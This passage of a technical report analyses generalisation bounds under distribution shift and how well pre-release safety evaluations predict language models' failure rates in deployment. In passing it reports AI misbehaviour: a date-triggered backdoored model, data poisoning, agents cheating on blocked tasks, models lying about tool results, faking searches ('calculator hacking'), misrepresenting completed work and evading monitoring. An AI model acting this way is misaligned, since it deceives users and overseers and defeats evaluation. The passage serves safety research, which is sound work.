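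R_dep ≤ R_emp + 2β + (4nβ + M)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) + M·TV(D_train, D_dep).

The same term corrects a held-out certificate for the change in inputs, with D_eval in place of D_train. The table shows upper limits on the deployment error rate at 95% confidence. The first two columns of results use the soft-margin bound for a filter with λ = 0.5 and zero training loss, and the last column assumes 10,000 held-out trials without a failure.

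| Total variation distance | 10,000 training examples | 1,000,000 training examples | 10,000 clean held-out trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 7.1% | 1.6% | 1.03% |
| 0.1 | 16.1% | 10.6% | 10.03% |
| 0.9 | 96.1% | 90.6% | 90.03% |

More data shrinks only the other terms. At a distance of 0.1, neither a million training examples nor a perfect test result brings the limit below 10%. Even a distance of 0.01 is too large for many safety purposes. To show that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 uses, the developer would need a distance below 0.0001, meaning the two distributions are almost identical.

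The term can't be smaller if the developer knows only the total variation distance. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which the error rate rises by exactly that distance. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label is 0 for inputs between 0.97 and 0.99, and 1 for all others. The classifier answers 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold is 0.97, which gives wrong answers only for inputs above 0.99, so the error rate is 1%. If all deployment inputs are above 0.99, the error rate is 100%. The total variation distance is 0.99, and 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.

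In other cases the term is far too pessimistic. If every deployment conversation includes a date later than any in the test, the two distributions don't overlap and the total variation distance is 1, even if the model ignores dates. Mansour and colleagues say that their l₁ bound is generally uninformative, because the distance can be large even when a model performs well on the new distribution.

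### The correct answers can change too

Mansour and colleagues measure the distance between input distributions and assume that the correct answer to each input stays the same. If items also include what counts as a correct answer, the bound with TV covers changes in both the inputs and the correct answers. Alternatively, a bound can have a separate term for changed answers. Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) gives such a bound for classifiers, in which one term is the TV between the input distributions and another is the average difference between the two labelling rules.

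The two companies send the disk-space agent identical requests, so the first term is zero. If the correct action differs between the companies in half of all cases, the second term is 0.5.

### Can a developer estimate the distance?

The distance is hard to bound from above. If a classifier can tell training items from deployment items with accuracy a, given equal numbers of each, then TV is at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 95% shows that TV is at least 0.9. But failing to find an accurate classifier doesn't prove that TV is small, because one might still exist. More generally, *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) describes worst-case shift bounds as "intractable without strong assumptions on what is observable".

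Mansour and colleagues propose a less demanding measure, the *discrepancy distance*. For a set H of models, it is the largest amount by which any two models' average disagreement differs between the two distributions. A change in dates does not affect it if no model in H uses dates, and a developer can estimate it from unlabelled inputs if H is simple enough. This advantage mostly disappears for large language models because they can respond to almost any feature of an input. For yes-or-no losses, the discrepancy may therefore be nearly as large as TV.

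Their bound also needs the disagreement between the best models in H for training and for deployment. Finding the best deployment model requires graded deployment examples. Such obstacles are common. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) list 24 groups of learning bounds and mark 16 as containing a term that can't be estimated. The survey includes stability results without a divergence term, but these apply to learners that train on labelled examples from the new distribution, so there is no shift left to account for.

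### Published bounds that combine stability and shift

Some researchers have combined stability with a shift term to study *domain generalisation*, in which a model trains on data from several sources and must then handle a new one. *MVDG* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2021) trains image classifiers on sequences of small tasks, each imitating a change of source. Its Theorem 1 contains the stability terms of Theorem 12, with n counting task sequences, plus a second stability coefficient for the tasks within a sequence. The bound also includes half the largest divergence between any training source and the new one. Training on more tasks can reduce the stability terms but leaves the divergence unchanged.

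The divergence term in that theorem can also be too small. Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Suppose a fixed model fails only on one type of item, which makes up 50% of training items and 60% of deployment items. Its failure rate rises by 0.1, but half the KL divergence is only about 0.01. With β = 0 and enough task sequences, the theorem's bound would be below the true failure rate.

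Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, also adds a divergence term but defines stability differently. Zheng measures how much one model's average loss changes when data from another source replace the data from one of the original sources, rather than comparing two models. Stability here means that the model performs consistently across sources, so it is a property of the model instead of the training procedure, and a model that fails on every item is perfectly stable.

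Zheng's definition is closer to what a safety tester wants to know, since a model that behaves consistently in ten environments may be more likely to behave the same way in an eleventh. But the bound's divergence term doesn't depend on how consistent the model is. It is 2√2·M times the average distance between the training sources and the new ones, measured by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. That distance ranges from 0 to about 0.83, and the bound is vacuous once the average exceeds 0.35. Zheng writes that "there is nothing we can do about this term", because the new data are unavailable during training.

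The stability term in Zheng's bound, as stated, doesn't follow from the proof. After applying McDiarmid's inequality, the proof uses the error ε multiplied by the number of examples in one place and ε alone in another. The multiplied value appears in the formula for the probability, but not in the event whose probability the formula bounds. The divergence term doesn't depend on this step.

Neither paper's stability condition reduces the penalty for a shift in the inputs. Bousquet and Elisseeff's kind of stability can't reduce it without further assumptions, as the procedure that always returns Hilton's model shows.

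### What unlabelled deployment data can't settle

A developer might hope to do better by collecting real requests, even without grading the responses. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues studied this situation, in which a learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution, and may use any algorithm.

They consider three assumptions that might make learning possible. *Covariate shift* means the inputs change but the correct label for each input doesn't. *Similar inputs* means the two input distributions look nearly the same to the models in a set H, roughly in the sense of the discrepancy distance. *Low joint error* means some model in H does well on both distributions. Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and low joint error together are enough.

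The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift can't replace either of the other two assumptions. For simple sets H such as threshold rules, a learner can fail badly even when covariate shift holds and the inputs are similar. Any learner, however much data it has, has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more under some labelling of the deployment inputs. The same is true when covariate shift holds and the joint error is low.

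In the proof for similar inputs, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. Training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and deployment inputs are the even-numbered points. A threshold rule can hardly distinguish the two sets because they alternate. But no input occurs in both, so the covariate shift assumption does not constrain the labels in deployment, which could all be 0 or all be 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and any model's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

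This argument covers every learner, including those with β = 0, so adding a stability requirement wouldn't help. It also applies to a tester who only wants to estimate a fixed model's failure rate. For example, logs from new customers might contain thousands of requests to free up disk space without recording which files other teams still need. An agent that always deletes the largest old file could have a failure rate near 0% or near 100%, and the requests would look the same in either case.

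One popular use of unlabelled data is to give more weight to training examples that resemble deployment inputs. In the threshold example, the top hundredth of training inputs gets nearly all the weight, the learner moves its threshold to include them, and the error rate in deployment falls from 100% to 0%. Ben-David and colleagues then change the example so that the correct label for those inputs is 0 in deployment, though it was 1 in training. The reweighted learner is now always wrong in deployment, while the ordinary learner makes no errors. The labelled training data and the unlabelled deployment inputs are the same in both versions, so the developer can't tell from them whether reweighting will help.

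Changing how the model represents its inputs doesn't avoid the problem. Some methods train a network to represent training inputs and new inputs similarly, in the hope that low error on the first will carry over to the second. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, construct a simple counterexample in which the representations match and training error is low, but the model still does badly on the new distribution. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a broader result for methods that have no information about the new distribution. If a representation is useful on some non-trivial new distribution, there are others on which it does worse than ignoring the input, because labels outside the training distribution are unconstrained.

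These theorems concern guarantees, and don't show that failure is likely in practice, because their proofs can use whichever labels are worst for a given learner. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* makes a related point by counting the labellings that fit the training data. If each input is either safe or unsafe to act on, exactly half of those labellings mark any given unseen input as safe, so a learner can't beat chance on unseen inputs if all labellings are equally likely. But the paper also notes that people and machines often learn well, which it attributes to a bias towards some explanations over others. A developer may reasonably expect a model that refuses to help with 50 kinds of attack to refuse a similar one. That expectation depends on an assumption about how the new attack relates to the old ones, and a stability coefficient provides no evidence for that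 assumption.

Unlabelled data can still help when such an assumption is strong enough. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner study cases in which a simple model is known to fit the new distribution perfectly and the two distributions are closely related. Even in these cases, the total amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, which is discouraging for systems that accept any text. However, in some of them most of the data can be unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, and the learner needs no more labelled examples than in ordinary learning. The impossibility results also assume that the learner has no labelled examples from deployment, so they do not apply to a developer who grades a sample of real uses.

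## Can stability be extended to changes in the training distribution?

The stability bounds discussed so far limit the effect of changing one training example, or a known number of them. A developer who expects a different mix of requests in deployment may want to change the whole training mix by giving some examples more weight than others. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) introduced *distributional stability*, which limits how much the trained model can change when these weights change.

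### Reweighting a training sample

Give each training example z_i a weight w_i, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Training then minimises Σ w_i·ℓ(g, z_i) + λ‖g‖². Ordinary training gives every example the weight 1/n. Let A(S, W) be the model that results from the weighting W. A training procedure is distributionally stable with constant β_w if any two weightings W and W′ of the same sample satisfy

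|ℓ(A(S, W), z) − ℓ(A(S, W′), z)| ≤ β_w·l₁(W, W′) for every input z.

Here l₁(W, W′) is the sum of the differences |w_i − w′_i|. It runs from 0 for identical weightings to 2 for weightings that have no example in common.

For the regularised procedures that Bousquet and Elisseeff studied, Theorem 1 gives β_w ≤ σ²κ²/(2λ). The proof is the same as for removing a single example, except that changing the weights alters the slope of the training loss by up to σκ·l₁.

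Removing one example is a special case. Its weight falls from 1/n to 0, and each of the other n − 1 weights rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1), so

l₁ = 1/n + (n − 1)·(1/(n − 1) − 1/n) = 2/n.

The loss then changes by at most σ²κ²/(λn). This is twice Bousquet and Elisseeff's figure, because they leave the other weights at 1/n.

Suppose 20% of a filter's training requests are in languages other than English, and the developer raises their share to 30% by reweighting. The English share falls from 80% to 70%, so l₁ = 0.2. With κ = σ = 1, the loss on any input changes by at most 0.1 when λ = 1 and at most 1.0 when λ = 0.1.

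The second limit is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1, and the first requires a very strong penalty. In the earlier soft-margin example, λ = 1 kept every score within 0.5 of zero, so even correct decisions had a loss of at least 0.5. But the same argument limits the change in the score itself to 0.1, so if one filter's score for a request is more than 0.1 from zero, the other filter makes the same decision.

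### What the guarantee compares

Averaging the inequality over any distribution D gives Proposition 2:

|R_D(A(S, W)) − R_D(A(S, W′))| ≤ β_w·l₁(W, W′).

The two risks belong to two models, the one the developer trained under W and the one the same procedure would have produced under W′. Both models are evaluated on the same inputs. The proposition doesn't compare one model's risk on D_train with its risk on D_dep.

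As with the replacement of k examples, a deployment guarantee follows only if the developer knows that the second model is safe in deployment. If the second model's deployment risk is 0.05 and the limit on the change is 0.1, the first model's risk is at most 0.15. But a developer who could measure the second model's risk on deployment inputs could usually measure the first model's risk directly. The main exception is when the second model is already deployed and its failure rate is known.

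The filter that relied on a template shows that a model can be completely stable under reweighting and still have a blind spot. In its training data, every harmful request followed the template and no harmless one did. Harmful and harmless examples both lead to the same weights on the two signals, so every weighting of the 10,000 examples produces exactly the same filter.

Reweighting helps only if the sample contains examples of the missing kind. If the developer had ten harmful requests without the template, giving them about 22% of the total weight would have the same effect as replacing 2,188 of the 10,000 examples with such requests. Each of the ten would then count about 280 times as much as each of the other examples, so one wrong label could do a lot of damage.

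### When the weights are estimates

Cortes and colleagues apply Proposition 2 to a more specific problem. They assume that the labelled training sample is a biased part of a larger pool of inputs from D_dep. If the training examples are weighted correctly, a fixed model's weighted average training loss equals its deployment risk in expectation. The developer has to estimate those weights, and distributional stability limits the harm from errors in the estimates.

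One method estimates how likely each kind of input was to enter the training sample, and weights it by the inverse. Let N be the size of the pool, K the number of kinds, p₀ the probability of the rarest kind, and B the largest weight before scaling, true or estimated. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risks under the true and estimated weights differ by at most

(σ²κ²B²/(2λ))·√((ln(2K) + ln(1/δ))/(p₀N)).

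If κ = σ = λ = 1 and a million inputs fall into ten kinds, the rarest making up 1% of them, then the limit at 95% confidence is 0.05 when B = 2. If one kind had only a 10% chance of entering the training sample, B would be at least 10 and the limit would be at least 1.2.

In experiments, this method (with kinds defined by a decision tree) reduced the average error on all nine regression datasets tested. A second method, which matches the average features of the two samples, increased the error on four of them. The researchers had deliberately chosen biases for which perfect weights would help a lot, so the gains are likely to be smaller elsewhere.

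All of this requires D_train and D_dep to have the same support, meaning every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in training. The template filter's data don't meet this condition.

### Discrepancy distance

Unlike the l₁ distance, the discrepancy distance of Mansour and colleagues ignores any difference between two distributions that doesn't affect how much two models in a set H disagree. For distributions P and Q over inputs,

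disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of |E_P[ℓ(h(x), h′(x))] − E_Q[ℓ(h(x), h′(x))]|,

where ℓ(h(x), h′(x)) is the loss of h when h′ supplies the correct answer.

Suppose every training input is x = 1, every deployment input is x = −1, and H contains the functions h(x) = wx for w between −1 and 1. The inputs don't overlap, so the l₁ distance is 2, its maximum. But any two functions in H differ by the same amount at −1 as at 1, so the discrepancy is zero.

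Section 4 of their paper uses this distance in a result about regularised training. Let h be the model that training produces from a sample of D_train, and h′ the one it would have produced from a correctly labelled sample of D_dep. Theorem 11 limits the difference between their losses on any input, including inputs from neither sample:

|ℓ(h′, z) − ℓ(h, z)| ≤ κσ·√(disc/λ),

where disc is the discrepancy between the two samples. With κ = σ = λ = 1, a discrepancy of 0.01 allows a change of 0.1, the same as l₁ = 0.2 allowed under distributional stability.

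The theorem assumes that the loss is convex and that one function in H gives the correct answers in both samples. Suppose the correct answer is always 1 in the example with x = 1 and x = −1. No function in H gives that answer at both inputs, so the second assumption fails. Training on x = 1 leads to a positive w and training on x = −1 to a negative one, so the two models disagree everywhere even though the discrepancy is zero.

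When the assumption holds, the developer can show that h′ does well without labelling any deployment data. Let f be the function that gives the correct answers. Its loss is zero, so its training objective is just λ‖f‖². The model h′ minimises that objective, so its average loss on the deployment sample is at most λ‖f‖². Adding the theorem's limit gives, for the model the developer actually has,

average loss of h on the deployment sample ≤ λ‖f‖² + κσ·√(disc/λ).

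A weaker penalty shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. With κ = σ = ‖f‖ = 1, the best choice of λ gives a limit of 0.41 for a discrepancy of 0.01, and 0.09 for a discrepancy of 0.0001. This guarantee applies to deployment, but it requires a very small discrepancy and an assumption about the correct answers that unlabelled data can't confirm.

Theorem 12 covers squared loss when the correct answers differ between training and deployment. Suppose outputs and answers lie between −1 and 1, κ = λ = 1, and the two sets of answers typically differ by 0.1 on the training inputs. Even with zero discrepancy, the bound on the change in squared loss is 0.4. If λ is 0.1 instead, the bound is 4, the largest value the loss can take.

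Mansour and colleagues also give algorithms that choose training weights to minimise the discrepancy. For yes-or-no losses, they prove that no weighting can reduce the discrepancy below a certain level. For example, if 10% of deployment inputs fall in a region with no training examples, and two models in H disagree on exactly that region, the discrepancy is at least 0.1 under every weighting.

### Data that arrive in sequence

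Usage logs are not independent draws, because one message in a conversation affects the next. In *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008) extended stability bounds to sequences in which this dependence fades. Their coefficient φ(k) is the most that knowing the sequence up to some point can change the probability of an event at least k steps later. A sequence is φ-mixing if φ(k) falls to zero as k grows.

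The swapping proof needs an example that is independent of the rest of the sample. Mohri and Rostamizadeh get close to this by discarding the b items on either side of it. Stability limits the effect of the discarded items, and φ(b) limits the dependence that remains. Their Theorem 10 implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the empirical risk and the expected loss on the next item is at most

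(6b + 1)β_rep + 6Mφ(b) + (1 + 2Σφ(i))·(2(b + 1)β_rep + 2Mφ(b) + M/n)·√(n·ln(2/δ)/2).

If the items are independent, b and φ are zero and the bound has the same form as Bousquet and Elisseeff's. With a million independent examples, M = 1, β_rep = 1/n and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.004. If each item can depend strongly on the nine before it but not on earlier ones, choosing b = 10 gives a bound of 0.59.

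Dependence is a separate problem from distribution shift. The theorem still assumes that the sequence is *stationary*, meaning that a run of consecutive items has the same distribution whenever it starts. A product that attracts new kinds of customer violates this assumption, as does a model whose behaviour changes in 2032. Mohri and Rostamizadeh discuss sequences whose distribution changes but leave them out, partly because a model's risk would then depend on the date. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi, 2024) drops the requirement that the training procedure be stable but still assumes a mixing process.

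In *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018) drop the assumptions of stationarity and mixing, and their results include an analysis of stable procedures. To account for the dropped assumptions, their bounds contain another discrepancy term. This term is the largest difference, over all models in the set, between a model's expected loss on the next item and a weighted average of its expected losses on past items.

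Choosing the weights well can reduce the discrepancy. If the next request depends only on the current one, the developer can use only past steps that began with the same request, which makes the discrepancy zero but leaves fewer examples. Under further assumptions, the developer can estimate the discrepancy from data. Collecting more past data doesn't reduce the discrepancy if none of it resembles what comes next.

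### Language models and other neural networks

The kernel results would be hard to apply to a language model. Its training data would need the same support as D_dep, a condition that fails as soon as users mention a tool or event newer than the data. The training objective isn't convex, so the argument about the minimum doesn't apply. The objective would also need a penalty strong enough to make β_w small.

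The poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues suggest that β_w is very large in pretraining. If we treat the clean and malicious documents as one pool, replacing 250 of n equally weighted training documents moves a total weight of 250/n from clean documents to malicious ones, so l₁ = 500/n. If this changes the loss on a triggered input by nearly 1, β_w must be at least about n/500. For a dataset of 100 million documents, β_w would be at least about 200,000, and the guarantee would become vacuous once l₁ reached 0.000005. For regularised kernel methods, by contrast, the upper bound on β_w doesn't grow with n.

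The theorem does apply to a simple filter that takes its features from a language model with fixed weights, provided the filter's own training is convex and regularised. For filters with hidden layers, recent work computes bounds numerically instead of using the formula. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) presents the interval method described earlier as a general way to bound every model that training could reach if someone removed, added or altered some of the data. The certified limits are never too low, but they may be much too high.

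Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use these intervals to compute certificates that are closely related to distributional stability. The certificates don't require convexity or shared support, because the new examples can be anything. For the classifier trained on 500 tweets, a shift of l₁ = 0.2 corresponds to replacing 50 of them. The intervals would have to stay narrow with that many changes, which is easier with larger training batches. Like the kernel results, the certificates compare two models on the same input and don't establish that either is safe.

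Other recent theory on neural networks still concerns changes to single examples. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) splits the effect of replacing one training example into the direct change in the initial gradient and the change in how the rest of training turns gradients into predictions. This gives an estimate of how stable a particular training run is to that replacement, but not to a change in the whole distribution.

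### How large a shift would a fixed model survive?

Some researchers use "stability" for properties that don't involve retraining. For example, *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) uses "distributional stability" to mean how much a language model's answers vary across different draws of the examples in its prompt.

A measure with more bearing on safety scores is the smallest shift that would push a fixed model's risk past a chosen threshold. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define it as

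I_y(P) = the smallest KL(Q‖P) over distributions Q on which the model's expected loss is at least y.

Here P is the distribution of the test data and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate instead of having to guess how large the shift will be. Finding Q looks difficult, but the problem reduces to a search over one number t:

I_y(P) = max over t of t·y − ln E_P[e^(t·loss)].

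The worst distribution multiplies each item's probability by a factor proportional to e^(t·loss), which makes failures more common without changing their relative proportions.

For yes-or-no failures with a test failure rate of p, the formula becomes

I_y = y·ln(y/p) + (1 − y)·ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)).

This depends only on p and y, so it gives no information about a model beyond its failure rate. To learn more, the developer has to restrict the shifts considered. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) does this by letting the distribution of one variable change while the conditional distribution of everything else given that variable stays fixed.

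The two office agents from the first section show the difference. The first cheated on a quarter of blocked tasks and no others, while the second cheated on 1% of tasks, whether or not they were blocked. The table gives the smallest KL divergence that brings each agent's failure rate to 5%.

| Agent | Failure rate in the test | Any reweighting of test items | Only the share of blocked tasks changes |
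|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | 0.071 | 0.298 |
| Rival | 1% | 0.041 | No such shift exists |

If any reweighting is allowed, the first agent looks more stable, but only because it failed less often in the test. If only the share of blocked tasks can change, the rival is safe under any shift, while the first agent reaches a 5% failure rate once blocked tasks make up 20% of its work. The restricted measure ranks the agents correctly for a customer with many blocked tasks, but the developer had to know which variable to examine.

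Gupta and Rothenhäusler report e^(−KL), which they call the s-value, and suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. The first agent's restricted s-value is 0.74, so this rule would have flagged it.

Namkoong and colleagues give a practical case for such measures. They trained two models to predict whether people use healthcare services. The models were almost equally accurate on new data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. In the researchers' experiments, the designs that scored as most stable on the measure kept performing well under a range of shifts.

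Both measures cover only shifts within the support of the test distribution. A model that never failed in the test gets a perfect rating, because reweighting successes can't produce a failure. Hilton's model would also get a perfect rating if it were tested before 2032.

*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) allows the inputs to change as well as their weights. It sets one penalty for moving an input and another for changing its weight, then finds the smallest total penalty that brings the risk to the threshold. If the penalty for moving inputs is infinite, the measure reduces to the two earlier ones. For yes-or-no failures, the penalty for moving an input depends on its distance to the nearest input on which the model fails.

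A model with a perfect test score can therefore still get a poor rating. For Hilton's model, the nearest failing input might be an ordinary test prompt with a later date. The developer needs a sensible measure of distance between texts and a way to search for failures. If the search never tries a different date, the model will again look perfectly stable. The main version of Blanchet and colleagues' stability measure also keeps the correct answer to each input fixed, so it wouldn't detect that deleting the same large file is safe at one company and harmful at another.

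## How far do safety evaluations miss deployment behaviour, and why?

None of these measures shows how far real safety scores have been from failure rates in use. Measuring that gap requires making a forecast before release and then counting what happens afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They used deployment simulation, in which the candidate model writes new replies in a random sample of recent conversations.

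An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and a grader checks each reply for every tracked kind. The forecast is the share of replies that fail. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

The study tracked 20 kinds of failure, with GPT-5 as the grader. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned. Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome makes the comparison fair, but it hides grader error. If the grader misses half of all lies about tool results in both settings, a forecast can match the measured outcome and still be half the true rate.

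The conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, temporary chats and anything with a file attached.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

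### How good were the forecasts?

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts, real conversations it selected because earlier models misbehaved in them. These prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gave 27 changes to forecast over three releases. The failure rate in deployment changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

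The advantage is smaller than these percentages suggest. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0%. These prompts therefore predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, both methods were right in 7 of 9 categories.

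The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. *Calculator hacking* means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
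| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Across all 20 categories, the median forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, and 15 forecasts were within a factor of 2. However, the nine largest errors were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

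The simulation did not beat a simple rule that assumes each failure will stay as common as it was with the previous model, although the team had predicted it would. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Many failures were about as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2, and the rule is hard to beat when little changes. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other nine.

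The scoring method also gives common failures more weight. Lying about tools tripled, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly. But its underestimates for fabricated facts and calculator hacking worsened its score more than that accurate forecast improved it. For calculator hacking, the simple rule would have been off by a factor of 3, compared with 21 for the simulation.

The team also compared the simulation with forecasts based on the challenging prompts. To turn failure rates on these prompts into forecasts for real use, it fitted a line for each category to data from the three earlier releases. The simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the team doesn't treat this result as confirmatory, because it had corrected a mistake in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts from before the release, the difference wasn't statistically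 significant (p = 0.13).

The challenging prompts were least useful when the model passed them all. GPT-5.4 failed 0.0% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which led to a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The rate in deployment was 11.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0.

The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 0.003% of replies, and its audit of real conversations found none. It's less clear how much the audit would miss. In a retrospective check, it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

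### Where the forecast errors came from

It would be natural to blame most of the error on changes in what users ask. Williams and colleagues could check this, because they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release. Let F be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, G the simulated rate from GPT-5.4's conversations, and P the rate in real use. Then

P/F = (P/G)·(G/F).

G/F shows the effect of changing the conversations, because the model and the simulation stay the same. P/G shows the effect of differences between the simulation and the real product, because the model and the source of the conversations stay the same.

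In this study, the largest errors came mainly from P/G, not from changes in the inputs. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

The team suspects the main problem was that it generated replies with different software than ChatGPT uses. It has since fixed this. Tools that rely on changing files and services are still hard to reproduce, and letting an unreleased model use the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

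In a separate experiment with about 120,000 internal Codex sessions, the team had another language model imitate the tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and guessed which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra information. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. A better judge might still be able to tell them apart.

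For GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI ran a deployment simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Input shift may still matter for hand-written tests, because the error breakdown covers only a very small shift. The factor of 2.5 reflects the difference between ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 and those with its successor a few months later. Even the challenging prompts, which come from real conversations, unlike hand-written tests, are much further from typical use. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the challenging prompts about harassment and 16.9% of those about violence, while its failure rates in use were 0.063% and 0.014%. The test rates were about 330 and 1,200 times the rates in use.

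The lack of safeguards during testing may explain part of this difference. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it runs such tests without system-level safeguards.

Deliberately hard tests can still show whether a model is improving. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI built adversarial tests from the failures it saw. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. It also recommends that tests match the inputs and task lengths of deployment.

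### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside testers don't have access to recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Forecasts based on 100,000 of them were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

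Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of forecast failure rates were within a factor of 11 of the rate in use, across five models and 19 kinds of failure. Since the rates span four orders of magnitude, the forecasts can distinguish common failures from rare ones. They are of little use for checking whether a model stays under a fixed limit, because a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies could mean an actual rate anywhere from about 1 to 110.

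Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large in six categories related to agentic work, such as lying about tools, as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that ratio, since forecasts across all the misalignment categories were off by a factor of only 3.6 on average. WildChat has little data on agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

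Outsiders also usually can't read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models appear in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agree on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs, although their inputs are very different. This may be because models differ in a general tendency to behave safely, or because both rankings mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and neither ranking comes from real use.

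*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding agent sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work as complete in 0.26% of replies. The products differ, but part of the gap may arise because one rate is per session and the other is per reply. If each reply has an independent 0.26% chance of failure, a session with eight replies has a 2% chance of at least one failure. A forecast therefore has to state whether its rate is per reply or per session.

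### How different do tests look from real use?

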